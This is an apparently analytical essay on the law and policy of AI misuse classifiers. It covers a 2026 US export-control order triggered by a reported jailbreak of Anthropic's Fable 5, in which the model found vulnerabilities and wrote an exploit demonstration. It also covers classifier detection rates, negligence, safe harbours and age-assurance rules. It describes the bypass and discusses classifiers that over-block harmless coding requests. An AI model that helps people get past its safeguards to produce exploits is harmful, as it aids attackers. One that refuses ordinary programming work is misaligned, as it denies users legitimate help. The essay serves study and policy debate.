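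The provider could eliminate the five by blocking whole fields of engineering, but the model would then be of little use to people who work in them. Just Security concludes that regulators probably can't expect zero failures. It proposes stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for ordinary dual-use information. It also recommends that the government consider whether foreign models give the same answers, since blocking an answer from an American model achieves little if a Chinese model will provide it.

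### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule that addresses remote access through a duty to investigate customers. Chinese companies had been able to avoid the controls on shipping advanced American chips to them by renting the chips in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export the chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

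The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between data centres they run as one system.

Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. This goes further than the US bank rule, which generally requires banks to identify owners with at least 25%. The duty also continues after the sale. A data centre that later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence.

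The rule depends mostly on who the customer is and how much computing power they get, not on what they do with it. The main exception is that it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. A data centre doesn't have to read its customers' data or judge the purpose of each calculation.

The rule's legal basis is also more conventional than the June order's. The rule controls the export of physical chips according to their expected use, so Commerce did not have to show that renting out computing power is itself an export. Wiley reads the rule as narrowing BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it.

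The exporter's knowledge at the time of the transaction determines whether it needs a licence. If a customer hides its Chinese parent behind convincing documents and nothing else looks wrong, the exporter may not have broken any rule. Its position would be much worse if it had ignored an obvious red flag.

Commerce could write a similar rule for AI models that requires a licence when a provider knows that a customer from a listed country is using a model heavily or for a forbidden purpose. The classifier's alerts would then work as red flags.

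## What happened when the US government acted on a jailbreak of Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable was coming, and that the government had not objected. That Friday, the government put both models under export control after hearing of a jailbreak.

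### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night and shared its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

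An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said that during a call at 1 p.m. on Friday, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department fairly regularly uses such letters to require licences for chip sales to particular customers in China. This letter covered every foreign person, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

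Lutnick cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a rule in the EAR that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

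Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for that fear, but it knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for Canadian or Danish nationals. Both authorities also depend on treating access to a hosted model as an export, which is doubtful.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not keep serving only Americans and suspended both models for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, lost access too. HSF Kramer, another law firm, noticed that Anthropic then updated its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order.

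### How serious was the bypass?

Administration officials described something close to a universal jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports them as saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday night, describes a much smaller problem. The company wrote that the technique was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It later tested whether other models could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could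 produce the same exploit demonstration.

Most of the public evidence supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, though it isn't clear how many had seen the report. Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with officials. The officials who spoke of a full bypass gave Fox Business no example of an attack that only a Mythos-class model could have produced.

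However, Anthropic's own account changed. On 12 June it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It first mentioned the exploit code in its post of 30 June, where it described the whole episode as routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin. Yet the list it published after the relaunch puts exploit development in the high-risk group, which Fable is supposed to block. By that list, the failure to block the exploit code looks like a real false negative, though it probably did little harm because an attacker could have got the same code from Haiku.

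The dispute over facts reflects a deeper disagreement about which misses should count. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two theories of control. On an incremental-risk view, a regulator asks whether a model gives an adversary something that other tools don't. On a capability-based view, a sensitive capability is enough to justify control, even if it is available elsewhere. Suppose attackers get 100 answers past a classifier, and weaker public models would have given them 95 of those. A regulator would worry about only the other five misses on the first view, but about all 100 on the second.

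Anthropic was arguing from incremental risk. Hoefer thinks the case for a capability-based rule is better than its critics admit, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and proof that it is new may arrive too late. Such a rule is also easier to run, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. One official seemed to favor this approach, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration.

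### The complaint about Anthropic's response

Officials also faulted Anthropic's response to the problem. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had moved to fix the bypass or pause access, instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated, "this would have never happened". People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. They told Fox Business that officials had given no details in their first call, and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

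Bank regulators also punish companies that leave known faults unrepaired, but Shinhan Bank America had years to repair its faults. Anthropic says it had an hour and a half and no description of what it was supposed to repair. If the administration is right that the talks began early that morning, Anthropic had longer, but still less than a day.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one official gave a further reason that was unrelated to Anthropic's conduct. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic could not have met that condition by improving Fable's classifiers.

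### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for approved organisations on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

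So the government had released the version with fewer safeguards first. This makes sense if officials were relying on who the users were, because Commerce could check a list of companies, but anybody could open a Fable account and try a jailbreak. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these trusted partners, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

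Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in his letter: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

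Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, points out that the letter gives no criteria for bringing the controls back. It also contains no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic made more specific promises in its own announcement. Before broadly releasing a model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will let government testers try the model and its safeguards. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so they can test those too. It also opened a channel on HackerOne, where security researchers report flaws, and said it was setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

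These three commitments resemble a bank's programme duties. Anthropic could break one, for instance by delaying action on a jailbreak report for a month, even if its classifier remained just as accurate. A new jailbreak would not in itself break any of them, though Lutnick could still treat it as a change in circumstances.

### What the 99% figure measures

During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

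Anthropic's figure is the detection rate for one known attack, and it doesn't measure how well the classifier detects jailbreaks overall. Suppose people make 1,000 jailbreak attempts against Fable, 200 of them with Amazon's technique, and the classifier blocks 198 of those 200. If it also blocks 95% of the other 800, its overall detection rate is 95.8%. If it blocks only half of the other 800, the overall rate is 59.8%.

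Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made, how much it varied the wording, or whether it kept the test prompts separate from the training examples. A classifier that has learned from hundreds of versions of one trick should do very well on another version of it. An attacker who knows that Anthropic has closed this route will look for another.

It is also unclear how much harm the blocks prevent. If Anthropic is right that the technique produced only routine defensive work, most of the requests that the new classifier stops are harmless and are blocked because they resemble those in the report. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. The settlement might therefore have led to a programmer being refused help with a broken login page.

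The other technical evidence came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is better evidence than a company's test of its own product, but it comes from Anthropic's account, which doesn't give the results or the pass mark.

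The praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government because Amazon had bypassed those same safeguards. One explanation is that CAISI and Lutnick were judging different things. A tester can find a system much harder to break than any other and still break it occasionally, and a cabinet secretary may decide that even occasional failures are too many for a model this capable.

### Challenges in Congress and in court

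On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which evaluations the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the order, and requested answers by 26 June.

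The members also asked whether Commerce had complied with a part of the Export Control Reform Act that requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to sign off on "is informed" letters. That may well be right for the military-intelligence rule, which provides for such letters, but it does less to answer the members' question about the emerging-technology power.

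Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, but he did not describe what it had found before 12 June.

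The courts never decided these questions. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "existential" and asked the court to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued in its complaint that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

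Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic was never a party to the case and negotiated with the government over the order instead of suing. As a result, neither Commerce nor the next company to receive such a letter will have a ruling to rely on.

### Voluntary review and an unpublished framework

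Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary procedure for developers of certain advanced models to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Officials can use that access to assess the models' cyber capabilities and other security risks. The executive order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Fox Business' sources said the government had told Anthropic that Fable's release would be the first test of this procedure.

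The export controls made the voluntary review look less optional. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at [its] disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's procedure. At the administration's request, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners in late June before releasing it more widely in July.

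The executive order gave officials 60 days to work out the details, including classified benchmarks for deciding which models the review covers. On 4 August, the White House showed a draft to companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It had no plans to publish the document, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

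The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, two weeks after the White House agreed a separate voluntary accord with AI companies. Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has access to it.

Public descriptions of the secret framework suggest that it is meant only to identify models with dangerous cyber abilities and arrange early access to them, though it might also contain a minimum detection rate for classifiers. A developer could learn from such benchmarks that its model needs review without learning how good its safeguards have to be. Hoefer identified this gap in June, noting that CAISI already evaluates models but that no published standard connects its findings to particular restrictions.

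### Which failure rate did officials accept?

WIRED reported that officials wanted Anthropic to block all jailbreaks. If so, they lifted the controls without getting that. On the day Lutnick lifted them, Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks and that it expected people to find more of them in Fable. Even Amazon's technique still got something past the safeguards in a small fraction of cases. None of the three commitments in Lutnick's letter, as lawyers and journalists have reported them, requires Anthropic to block every jailbreak. Three days before Lutnick lifted the controls, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

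So the government tolerated a failure rate above zero, at least for a company that had just repaired the reported fault and promised to cooperate. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic's announcement and describes an attack that the company had trained its classifier to stop, so it doesn't show what rate the government requires. Neither the government nor Anthropic publicly justified its position with an overall detection rate for Fable, before or after the repair.

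The order is also poor evidence about what existing law required of the classifier. Lutnick imposed a new licence requirement and threatened penalties for ignoring it, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule between 9 and 12 June. The government restricted future access because it feared what might happen, whereas a bank that pays a sanctioned person has violated a prohibition already in force.

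Anthropic lost its two most capable models for 18 days, which may be worse for a provider than a fine. On the available evidence, the bypass that led to this gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but those results didn't protect it. A quick repair, outside testing and a working relationship with officials seem to have helped more. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported in September that the administration trusted Anthropic again because, in Lutnick's words, "They've done what we asked."

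## Would reasonable safeguards protect a provider under AI statutes and negligence law?

Suppose a provider blocks cyber requests that score above 0.4. Programmers complain about false positives, so the provider raises the threshold to 0.5. A week later, a request for an exploit scores 0.45 and gets through. The attacker uses the exploit to wreck machines at a factory, which costs the owner $20 million.

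Export law might not apply, because the attacker could be an American in Ohio. But the EU and three US states have passed laws for developers of the most capable models, and negligence law applies to them as it does to everyone else. Whether the provider complied with the AI statutes would not by itself determine whether it owes the factory money.

### What the AI statutes require

None of the four laws sets a maximum error rate for a classifier.

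| Law | Duty | Who judges | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
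| New York RAISE Act | Publish a detailed safety framework and follow it | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a yearly audit | Independent auditor, then the Attorney General through the courts | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

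Under the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of models with "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) must test those models with simulated attacks, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice.

Under the code, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, developers set their own standard of acceptable risk. They define measurable levels of dangerous capability, decide which safeguards each level needs and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also allow for error, partly because people may get around the safeguards. (The code calls this allowance a "safety margin", but it is different from the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks.) They may release the model only if the risk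 meets their standard.

The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking, and lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs as one example. The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and must state the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. A developer could write, for instance, that its reasoning fails if the classifier detects fewer than 95% of test attacks, but the code's measures on acceptable risk and safeguards don't require such a figure. LexisNexis reported that the drafters removed key performance indicators from the March 2025 version.

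If raising the threshold to 0.5 materially weakened the provider's case that the risk was acceptable, the provider should have reassessed the risk and updated its report before making the change. This rule in the code applies to a deliberate change to "a model". The provider would have only a weak argument that a classifier's threshold isn't part of the model, because the case for releasing the model depended on the classifier.

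The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine developers for intentional or negligent infringements. A company with €40 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. But a developer that carefully followed its duties should not be fined just because one harmful request got through.

The American laws mainly require developers to keep their own published commitments. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must describe how they apply safeguards and review whether these are adequate, but they decide what "adequate" means. The legislature wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but only in its statement of intent. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would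 have made reasonable care a legal duty, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes that bill as a stricter version of SB 53.

A developer that promises a detection rate in its framework and falls short could therefore face a penalty, like a bank that ignores its own accuracy threshold. A competitor that promised only to maintain strong safeguards might catch far fewer attacks without being penalized. This gives developers a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks.

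The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so giving an exploit to a human attacker may not count. The factory attack meets neither requirement. California's Attorney General could still seek a penalty if the provider had promised in its framework to test every threshold change and hadn't tested this one.

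The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic's argument that weaker models could write the same exploit as Fable 5 would therefore not fit this exception. The three state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a developer that reaches a dangerous capability with less computing has no duties under them for that model.

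New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and imposes nearly the same duties. It creates an office within NYDFS, the department that wrote the Part 504 rule for banks. This office can add reporting requirements, so it could perhaps require developers to report detection rates. It is less clear whether it could set a minimum rate.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an independent auditor to report each year whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency duties, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins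 Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass the audit with a weak classifier.

### Reasonable care and industry custom

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The factory's owner could sue for negligence without relying on any AI statute, but would have to prove that the provider owed the owner a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage.

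The provider might argue that the attacker caused the damage. US courts often accept this defence only if the misuse was unforeseeable, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). A provider that built a classifier to stop people from obtaining exploits would struggle to show that it could not foresee such requests. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, because they thought allowing such claims would be bad for society. Courts in different states could reach different answers for AI.

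Courts generally treat a failure to follow common safety practices as a strong sign of negligence, so a provider that ran no classifier while its competitors all did would have a weak defense. Following common practice is weaker evidence of reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

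In 1947 the judge in that case, Learned Hand, expressed the comparison as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

### Was it negligent to loosen the threshold?

The precaution here is keeping the threshold at 0.4. Suppose this would block 50,000 more harmless requests a year than a threshold of 0.5, and each block costs someone $2 in lost time or business. Suppose it would also stop two more harmful requests a year, each with a 1% chance of leading to an attack that does $20 million in damage.

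- Cost of the precaution: 50,000 × $2 = $100,000
- Expected harm prevented: 2 × 0.01 × $20 million = $400,000

On these figures, loosening the threshold was negligent. But if attackers could have obtained an equally good exploit elsewhere 95% of the time, the stricter threshold would prevent only $20,000 of expected harm, and loosening it would be reasonable. If a fallback model also answered the blocked requests and cut the cost of each false positive to 20 cents, the stricter threshold would cost only $10,000, and loosening it would again be negligent.

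Nobody could measure that 1% with much confidence, and juries seldom decide cases by this calculation. They would probably pay more attention to how the provider made its decision. A provider that had tested both thresholds on harmful examples, recorded why it accepted the extra misses and watched for problems afterwards could defend the change even though harm followed. Pleasing users is a legitimate aim, since false positives can stop defenders from fixing flaws. But if the only record were an email saying that customers were angry, the factory's lawyers would use it as evidence that the provider had been careless.

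The logs would also matter for causation. The stored score of 0.45 shows that the old threshold would have blocked this request and the new one let it through. Without that score, the factory might be unable to prove that the change made any difference. It might never learn that the attacker had used an AI model.

Complying with the state laws would not settle the case in the provider's favour. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless a legislature decides otherwise. The California, New York and Illinois laws preserve existing rights and remedies. The New York and Illinois laws also state that they create no new right for private parties to sue over a violation, so the factory would have to sue for negligence.

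The plaintiff could try to use a breach of the provider's framework as evidence. Courts often treat violating a statute as strong evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The provider would answer that these statutes are meant to prevent catastrophes, and that a $20 million attack by a human isn't one.

### Strict liability or reasonable care?

Under negligence law, if the provider took reasonable care, the factory has to bear the loss or claim on its insurance. Under strict liability, the provider would pay anyway. US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but are reluctant to extend it to other activities. Manufacturers of defective products also face a partly strict standard, but in 2024 courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical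 one.

Van der Merwe and colleagues see strict liability as having the advantage of giving a company a reason to invest in safety beyond what regulations require. A provider knows its classifier far better than any judge does, so if it has to pay for every harmful miss, it will look for improvements that no court would think to require.

The main objection to strict liability is that providers would block too much, because users bear much of the cost of false positives. In theory, a provider that bore the full cost of both misses and false positives would choose a sensible threshold. But in the version of the example where the stricter threshold costs $100,000 and prevents $20,000 of harm, the provider may bear only $5,000 of that cost, through lost business. If so, strict liability gives it a reason to keep the stricter threshold, even though people lose far more from the blocks than they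 gain.

Competition reduces this problem because frustrated customers can leave. Anthropic loosened its classifiers several times between August and November 2026, even though the export order had shown what could happen if they missed misuse. But competition is less help to a small group, such as virologists, whose business may not be worth the risk to any provider.

Providers may also withdraw a model if they can't meet an absolute rule. Anthropic did this in June, when it had no reliable way to exclude only foreign users. Under export law, according to Just Security, providers face a choice between making unreliable judgments about each answer, imposing blanket restrictions that make the model much less useful, and risking violations.

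### Proposals for a legal excuse

A safe harbour protects a company from liability or penalties if it meets a stated standard. The EU has a limited one. If European standards bodies adopt an official standard for these models, developers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. That presumption would help in a dispute with the Commission, but it wouldn't by itself defeat a claim from the factory.

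The state laws have narrower versions. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. In Illinois, a developer that follows a suitable federal rule can count as complying with the whole Act, but that rule would have to include independent audits at least roughly as demanding as those in Illinois.

Kierans and colleagues suggest borrowing from nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. A federal body could similarly certify AI developers' risk management, offering a liability cap as an incentive to take part. A cap makes a provider's exposure easier to insure, but it does not limit the harm, and victims of a very large accident might not recover all their losses. Nuclear operators also remain liable for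 harm that outsiders cause if the operators' security was inadequate, so a cap need not excuse an AI provider whose classifier is inadequate.

Just Security proposes tiered expectations for export-controlled information. Under this proposal, a regulator might expect a provider to block questions about missile guidance from all unverified users and to investigate every known miss. For ordinary machine tools, it might accept regular checks on a sample of answers. The proposal sets no error rate for either group. Such expectations could guide enforcement or reduce a penalty, much as OFAC's do, but a miss would still be a violation unless the government also changed the strict liability rule.

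### The British procedures defence

Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win business for it. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the directors knew, but the company has a complete defence if it proves that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

Since September 2025, large organisations have faced a similar offence of failing to prevent fraud by associated persons who intend to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation has a defence if its prevention procedures were reasonable in the circumstances, which could occasionally mean having none. The government's guidance on both offences covers risk assessment, checks on business partners, training, monitoring and commitment from senior managers, but does not set an error rate.

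A company raises the defence only after somebody has paid a bribe or committed a fraud, so a policy can be "adequate" even if it sometimes fails. But not every policy is adequate. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company that had discovered bribes and reported them itself. The company had argued that its general policies on honesty and its financial controls were enough for a business of its size. Larger bribery cases have often ended in settlements, so there are few rulings on what is adequate.

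These offences don't cover the factory case, because a customer who misuses a model is not acting on the provider's behalf. But a legislature could copy their structure by making a provider liable when a user obtained a forbidden capability, unless the provider proved that its safeguards were reasonable. In an ordinary negligence case, the factory has to prove that the provider was careless, even though the provider holds the test results and logs. Reversing the burden of proof would give providers a strong reason to keep good records, but it would be risky for a small provider that had been careful but couldn't afford to document everything.

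### Would a safe harbour protect weak practice?

If a safe harbour named a particular classifier design, providers would have little legal reason to replace it after attackers learned to beat it. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle is slow compared with Anthropic's release schedule, which included three versions of Fable in five months. It would be better to make the protection depend on continuing work, such as retesting the classifier and repairing reported jailbreaks promptly. The British standard of what is reasonable in the circumstances can also rise as technology improves, but a company can't be sure in advance that it has met that standard.

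Critics also worry that the industry would write its own standard. Under the state laws, developers already write the frameworks that bind them. Formal compliance can hide critical safety problems, as Kierans and colleagues say it did in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Outsiders can lead the drafting instead, as independent experts did for the EU code, but they would still need information from the companies, which know the most about how their classifiers fail.

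Negligence law provides another check if legislatures leave it in place. Companies may find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than to influence a single agency, and any of those courts could decide, as in the tugboat case, that the whole industry was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that a legislature may make compliance a complete defence, but they advise caution because regulators can fall behind the technology and usually know less about it than the companies do.

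## Which laws already accept detection technology that makes errors?

A safe harbour for misuse classifiers would need a standard for software that is known to make mistakes. Governments have already written a few such standards. British law relies on software that estimates people's ages and software that finds child abuse images, and US policy relies on software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. All three kinds of software make mistakes and have to work against people who are trying to fool them.

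### Age checks on pornography sites

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires sites that publish pornography to check visitors' ages, so that children are "not normally able" to see it. The word "normally" allows for some misses. The check has to be "highly effective" at telling children from adults, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, was responsible for explaining what that means.

Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* sets four criteria for age checks. Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age in tests. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* defines robustness as how well the method does so in actual use. A face scanner that works in a bright laboratory but fails on a cheap phone in a dark bedroom is accurate but not robust. A reliable method gives the same answer each time and bases it on trustworthy evidence.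 A fair method doesn't make many more mistakes about one group of people than about another.

Sites that estimate age from a face should also use a challenge age, as British shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are 18. Suppose the software's estimates follow a bell curve around a person's real age, with a standard deviation of three years. If a site admits everyone estimated to be at least 18, about 37% of 17-year-olds get in. If it admits only people estimated to be at least 25 and asks the rest for a document, the face scan lets in about 0.4% of 17-year-olds. But about 84% of 22-year-olds then have to produce a document, up from 9%. Anthropic's safety margin involves the same trade-off, with a weaker model in place of the document check.

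Ofcom only requires a site to deal with tricks that are easily accessible to children and that children could reasonably be expected to use. That probably includes borrowing an adult's face for the age scan, but probably not buying an expert forgery.

Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance*, written for social media and search services, lists methods that could be highly effective and methods that could not, such as asking users to declare their own age. According to Bristows' *The Safety Net* (2026), Ofcom has avoided confirming that any particular method meets the standard, so even a method on the first list may fall short. The provider has to judge its process against all four criteria together, and may accept less of one in exchange for more of another.

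Many providers asked Ofcom to set a numerical accuracy threshold for age checks because they wanted certainty. SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online* reports that Ofcom decided against a threshold such as 99% accuracy "at this stage". Ofcom left open the possibility of adding one once testing methods, industry standards and independent research had developed further.

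That was a sensible reason to wait, since a 99% threshold means little until somebody specifies the test. Suppose a company tries its scanner on 1,000 people, of whom 980 are either under 12 or over 30 and the remaining 20 are aged 17. If the scanner gets every easy case right but lets in half of the 17-year-olds, it is 99% accurate even though it does little to stop the children most likely to try to get in.

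Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In late 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nude images, £50,000 for having no age checks. It also fined AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites, £1 million for not having robust age checks. These were easy cases, but a site whose age scanner works fairly well and still admits 3% of 17-year-olds would find it harder to predict Ofcom's response.

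In June 2026 the UK technology secretary, Liz Kendall, asked Ofcom to clarify the standard for "highly effective" age assurance, according to Biometric Update's *UK tech secretary asks Ofcom to clarify what highly effective age assurance*. The article argues for a clear benchmark, on the grounds that standards for tyres and chairs include load ratings, and mentions doubts about whether Ofcom has the capacity to enforce the rules. The comparison with tyres is imperfect because people try to defeat age checks. Children share methods that work, so a rating from last year's test may no longer hold.

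### Accredited scanners for child abuse and terrorist material

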